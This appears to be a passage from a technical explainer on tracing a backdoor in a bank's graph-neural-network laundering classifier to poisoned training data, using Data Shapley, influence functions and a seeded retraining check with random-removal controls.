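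Suppose a bank's classifier labels a customer's network legitimate, but the customer turns out to be a money launderer. An explainer may correctly attribute the label to four mutually linked accounts in that network. To find out which training examples led the classifier to associate this pattern with legitimate customers, the investigator needs a score for each training network's influence on the prediction.

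### Training examples as players

Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou used Shapley's formula for this purpose in *Data Shapley* (2019). The players are training examples, or whole sources of data, and the payoff of a coalition is the performance of a model trained only on that coalition. An example's value is the average change in performance when it is added to the training set, taken over all the orders in which the examples could be added.

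A simpler measure is leave-one-out, the change in performance when one example is removed from the full training set. It fails when examples duplicate each other. Suppose a bank gets its data from three suppliers. X and Y each include enough triggers for the model to learn the backdoor, and Z is clean. The payoff is the share of trigger-carrying launderers missed by the trained model, which is 0.9 if the training set includes data from X or Y and 0 otherwise. Removing only X or only Y changes nothing, because the model still learns the backdoor from the other, so leave-one-out gives all three suppliers a score of zero. The Shapley values are 0.45 for X, 0.45 for Y and 0 for Z.

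This works only because the payoff measures the backdoor. Data valuation normally uses accuracy on validation examples, and a successful backdoor hardly affects accuracy on ordinary cases. Clean-label triggers are even harder to detect using accuracy, because the networks that carry them may well improve it and get positive values. The choice of validation examples can also distort the values, which is the subject of *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026).

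The other difficulty is computing time, since every payoff requires training a new model. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes the usual shortcut. The program adds the examples one at a time in random order and records each change in performance. Once further examples make almost no difference, it counts the remaining changes as zero and starts a new order. Without this truncation, 300 orders of 1,000 networks would take 300,000 training runs, or about seven months at one minute each.

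### Estimating a removal without retraining

Influence functions avoid the retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took them from robust statistics and used them to trace predictions back to training data. If $z$ is one of $n$ training examples and $t$ is the case under investigation, removing $z$ changes the loss on $t$ by approximately

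$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(t,\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

where $\hat\theta$ stands for the trained parameters. The gradient on the right measures how strongly $z$ pulls on the parameters. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse turns that pull into a shift of the parameters. The gradient on the left gives the effect of the shift on $t$.

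For a suspicious prediction, the investigator computes the loss on $t$ for the label the model gave. According to *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means the model would be less confident in its prediction without the training example, and a negative score means it would be more confident.

The estimate is a linear approximation. For example, if a model's only parameter is the average of its training values 1, 1, 1 and 5, removing the 5 lowers the parameter from 2 to 1, but the formula predicts a fall of only 0.75. With a thousand values, the error from removing one would be only 0.1 per cent, but it grows when many examples are removed at once. In this model, removing a tenth of the data makes the estimate 10 per cent too small.

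Backdoors usually need many examples, so the investigator has to estimate the effect of a group. Scores for single examples approximate the effect of leaving one example out. If 100 training networks teach the same trigger, each can have a score near zero because the other 99 still teach it. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, warn that the first-order influence approximation can be inaccurate for groups. Their second-order version tracked the true effects better on linear models.

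### Removing a node changes its neighbours

Removing a training example leaves the others unchanged if they are separate, such as photographs or the networks of different customers, but removing a node from a single large graph changes other nodes too. Chen and colleagues split the effect of removing a training node into two parts. The node's label no longer contributes to the loss, and its links disappear, which changes the vectors of the nodes around it.

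If D disappears from the five-account example in the first section, C averages only A and B, so its value after one round of message passing falls from 0.63 to 0.53. E loses its only neighbour and stays at 0.1 instead of rising to 0.45. Even if D had no label, the model would now train on different values for C and E. Chen and colleagues account for this by treating each changed neighbour as if its old example were removed and a new one with the same label were added.

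The formulas were derived for a GNN without nonlinear steps. On three citation networks, the estimated effects had a very good rank correlation with those measured by retraining, between 0.85 and 0.98, but this model is unusually simple.

The evidence for ordinary GNNs is mixed. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier estimates on a four-layer GNN in *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks*. For two measures of how information spreads through the graph, the estimates correlated with the actual effects at only 0.09 and 0.14. Their own method reached correlations of up to 0.95, and 0.84 for the validation loss when they inserted 100 edges at once.

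These figures don't compare the two methods on equal terms. Heo and colleagues checked the earlier estimates by retraining the model on the edited graph from its original starting point. They checked their own by fine-tuning the trained model with an objective that keeps it from changing much. The 0.95 therefore shows that their method predicts the result of a small adjustment, which may differ from what the model would have learned without the edge. They chose fine-tuning because the random starting point can affect the result of retraining such networks more than the data do.

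The analysis also separates two ways an edge affects a prediction. It changes the parameters during training, and it carries messages when the trained model makes the prediction. The two effects were similar in size and only weakly correlated. A claim of poisoning concerns the parameters, so if the suspicious account is in the same graph as the training data, the investigator should retrain without the suspect nodes, then restore them before repeating the prediction. Otherwise the prediction may change only because the account has lost some neighbours.

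### Valuing the parts of a graph

*Precedence-Constrained Winter Value for Effective Graph Data Valuation* (Chi, Jin et al., 2024) adapts Data Shapley to graphs under the name PC-Winter. A node can help a GNN learn in several places because it sends messages to several labelled nodes. PC-Winter counts each of these roles as a separate player, then adds up their values.

Suppose that only A and E have labels and the GNN has two layers. E receives messages from D, which has received messages from C and E. A receives messages from C, which has received messages from A, B and D. Counting each appearance of a node separately gives nine players, two of which are D. The payoff is validation accuracy after training on the players present.

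PC-Winter also restricts the joining orders. A player can join only after the one that passes on its messages, so C can't join E's group before D does. Once one member of a group has joined, the rest must join before another group starts. Of the 362,880 possible orders of the nine players, only 24 satisfy both rules. PC-Winter leaves out the orders in which C would be cut off, whereas GraphSVX would insert an average account in D's place.

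To test the values, Chi and colleagues removed the unlabelled nodes with the highest values from six benchmark graphs and retrained the model. Accuracy fell further than when they removed nodes ranked by Data Shapley, leave-one-out or number of links, or chosen at random, and on most datasets the difference was considerable. On the citation network Cora, a model trained with the top 10 per cent of edges reached 72.9 per cent accuracy, against 71.3 per cent with the full graph. Both experiments test how useful nodes and edges are to the model. A planted node that leaves accuracy unchanged would get a value near zero, as would thousands of harmless nodes.

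The follow-up paper, *Shapley-Guided Utility Learning for Effective Graph Inference Data Valuation* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025), instead keeps the trained model fixed and values the neighbours of the nodes to be classified. Since the true labels of those nodes are unknown, the method learns to estimate accuracy from signs such as the model's confidence. Like SHAP, it can't trace a prediction to the training data. It could even mislead on a backdoored model, because a trigger tends to make such a model confident in the wrong answer, which might give high values to the nodes carrying the trigger.

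### Mislabelled and poisoned examples

Wrong labels are easier to find than backdoors because they damage ordinary accuracy. In *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs*, Kumar and Hemachandra (2025) start with 50 nodes known to have correct labels and a GNN trained on the noisy ones. They estimate how removing each training node would change the loss on those 50 nodes. If the loss would fall by more than a set amount, they replace the training node's label with the model's most probable alternative. They then train a new GNN.

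The table gives accuracy on Cora, averaged over five runs. Random errors can change a label to any other class, while paired errors always change a given class to the same wrong class.

| Wrong labels | Ordinary GNN (%) | After correction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, random | 85.5 | 86.1 |
| 50%, random | 59.1 | 80.5 |
| 50%, paired | 43.7 | 51.8 |

The method helped much less with paired errors, which look more like the work of an attacker with one target label. When half of the labels were randomly wrong, the correction restored the true class for only 58 per cent of the mislabelled nodes it had identified.

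Kumar and Hemachandra checked their estimates against actual changes in the loss. The correlation was between 0.70 and 0.86 for single nodes and about 0.76 for groups, much higher than Heo and colleagues found for related estimates. Their GNN had only one hidden layer, though, and the two studies predicted different quantities, so an investigator would have to check the estimates on the detector in question. Memory is another limit, since even the small GNN for Cora has about 23,000 parameters, which gives $H$ over 500 million entries.

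To look for a backdoor the same way, one would replace the 50 clean nodes with examples of the suspicious behaviour. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) tried this on images with a planted trigger and changed labels, averaging the influence scores over 20 trained models. On MNIST's handwritten digits, every method scored poisoned training images as more influential over triggered test images than clean training images were, but only three methods did so on a second dataset, CoMNIST.

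*A General Framework for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Influence Graph* (2021) estimates the influence of every training example on every other, so it can start without a suspicious prediction. It looks for a group whose members all strongly influence each other, as examples with the same trigger should, but a common harmless pattern could also form such a group. According to *Delta-Influence* (2024), which traces anomalous predictions of poisoned models to training examples, gradient-based estimates take little compute but are often less reliable for complex models. Such estimates are best used to shortlist examples, which the investigator can then test by retraining.

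### The retraining check

Suppose an explainer or an influence estimate has singled out 40 of the bank's 1,000 training networks, all labelled legitimate and all with the four-account pattern. The check has five steps:

1. Define the suspicious behaviour before retraining anything. Here it is the share of 200 known laundering networks, kept out of training, that the classifier labels legitimate after the bank inserts the pattern.
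2. Train the classifier on the full data with several random seeds.
3. Remove the flagged subgraphs from the 40 networks and retrain with the same seeds and settings.
4. Remove random subgraphs of the same size from 40 other networks with the same label, and retrain again. Each seed gets a new random selection.
5. Measure the behaviour of all the models, along with their accuracy on ordinary networks.

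The fourth step is to check that removing the flagged subgraphs has a larger effect than removing random ones, because any removal shrinks the training data and damages the networks that remain. Chen and colleagues made this kind of comparison by removing the 15 per cent of training nodes that their estimates ranked as most helpful. Averaged over 25 runs, a GNN's accuracy on Cora fell to 57.9 per cent, compared with 80.2 per cent after random removal. On the PubMed network the figures were 75.2 and 77.3 per cent, a gap that could be mistaken for chance after only a few runs.

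All the numbers in the next table are invented. They show how often each classifier labels a laundering network legitimate, as a percentage of the 200 such networks that have the pattern.

| Seed | Full data | Flagged subgraphs removed | Random subgraphs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 12 | 90 |
| 2 | 88 | 9 | 86 |
| 3 | 94 | 15 | 92 |
| 4 | 85 | 31 | 89 |
| 5 | 92 | 13 | 88 |
| Average | 90 | 16 | 89 |

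Removing the flagged subgraphs almost eliminates the behaviour, while random removal leaves it intact. If both had the same effect, removing the flagged subgraphs would give the lower figure for all five seeds only one time in 32. The fourth seed shows why a single run isn't enough. If the classifiers label 8 per cent of the same networks legitimate without the pattern, the remaining 16 per cent suggests that the bank hasn't found every training example that causes the behaviour.

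If the attacker relabelled a laundering network as legitimate, removing the trigger leaves a false label that can still harm the model. The investigator should therefore do an extra run with the 40 networks removed entirely, and compare it with a control run that removes 40 random networks.

A negative result doesn't show that the flagged subgraphs are harmless. The attacker may have planted more triggers than the explainer found, and the remaining ones may be enough to keep the backdoor working. In the trials of PRAETORIAN, deleting the detected triggers and retraining often left the backdoor in place.

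### How a second test changes the odds

A likelihood ratio is how many times as likely a result is when the suspicion is true as when it is false. Multiplying the odds before a test by this ratio gives the odds after it.

Suppose that one in 100 of the patterns a bank examines was planted, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. A detector that flags 90 per cent of planted patterns and 10 per cent of harmless ones, like the one in the earlier base-rate example, has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the retraining check is positive for 80 per cent of the flagged patterns that were planted and 4 per cent of those that were harmless, its ratio is 20. After both results, the odds are

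$$\frac{1}{99} \times 9 \times 20 \approx 1.8$$

or about 1.8 to 1 in favour of planting. The flag alone left the odds at 1 to 11, but the check then discards 96 per cent of the flagged harmless patterns and only 20 per cent of the planted ones.

The multiplication is valid only if the second ratio holds among patterns that have already passed the first test. Two explainers run on the same model rarely meet this condition. If the model relies on one decisive salary payment, SHAP and integrated gradients will probably both highlight it and suggest a trigger. Suppose a second explainer also has a ratio of 9 on its own. Among the patterns the first one flagged, however, it flags 95 per cent of the planted ones and 80 per cent of the harmless ones. Its ratio there is only about 1.2, which raises the odds from 1:11 to about 1:9. Multiplying by 9 twice would wrongly give odds of about 4:5.

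The retraining check isn't fully independent either. Using new models helps against quirks of a single training run, but they learn from the same data. A harmless pattern that the classifier really uses, such as salary payments, can pass both tests, because a model can't learn to rely on a pattern that is missing from its training data. If the check were positive for 40 per cent of the harmless flagged patterns, its ratio would be 2 and the final odds about 1 to 5.5. The investigator can keep the ratio higher by testing for behaviour that harmless patterns seldom cause. For example, a salary payment may change the prediction in a borderline case, but it shouldn't make the classifier miss nine out of ten launderers.

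A bank can estimate these ratios by planting its own triggers in data it trusts and running both tests. The estimates will be too optimistic if real attackers use triggers that are harder to find.

### Records of origin, influence and intent

Records of where the data came from can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model. They matter especially for graphs because, as Jiang and Li point out, people can usually see that an image is mislabeled but can't judge a graph's true label by looking at its links and features.

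The most direct check is to compare the training networks with the bank's own payment ledger. If the six links among the four accounts don't appear there, someone or something added them after the payments were made. Version histories can show when the links first appeared and which program or person wrote them. Statistics on suppliers are weaker evidence. If a supplier provides 5 per cent of the data, we would expect two of the 40 flagged networks to come from it by chance. If 36 did, the supplier would deserve attention, although it may just specialise in family businesses.

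Without such records, even a perfect retraining check can't distinguish between the two banks described in the first section. Their training sets were identical but contained the pattern for different reasons, so removing the pattern would change both classifiers equally. The check does show that certain examples caused a behaviour, which is a good reason to remove or correct them whatever their origin.

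A missing ledger entry doesn't prove intent, because a faulty data migration can also create false links. Evidence of intent has to come from facts about the people involved, such as who had access, what they changed and whether they later used the pattern to move money. Deliberate tampering can also fail to influence the classifier. If an attacker plants too few triggers for the classifier to learn, the retraining check will be negative, but the ledger would still reveal the tampering.
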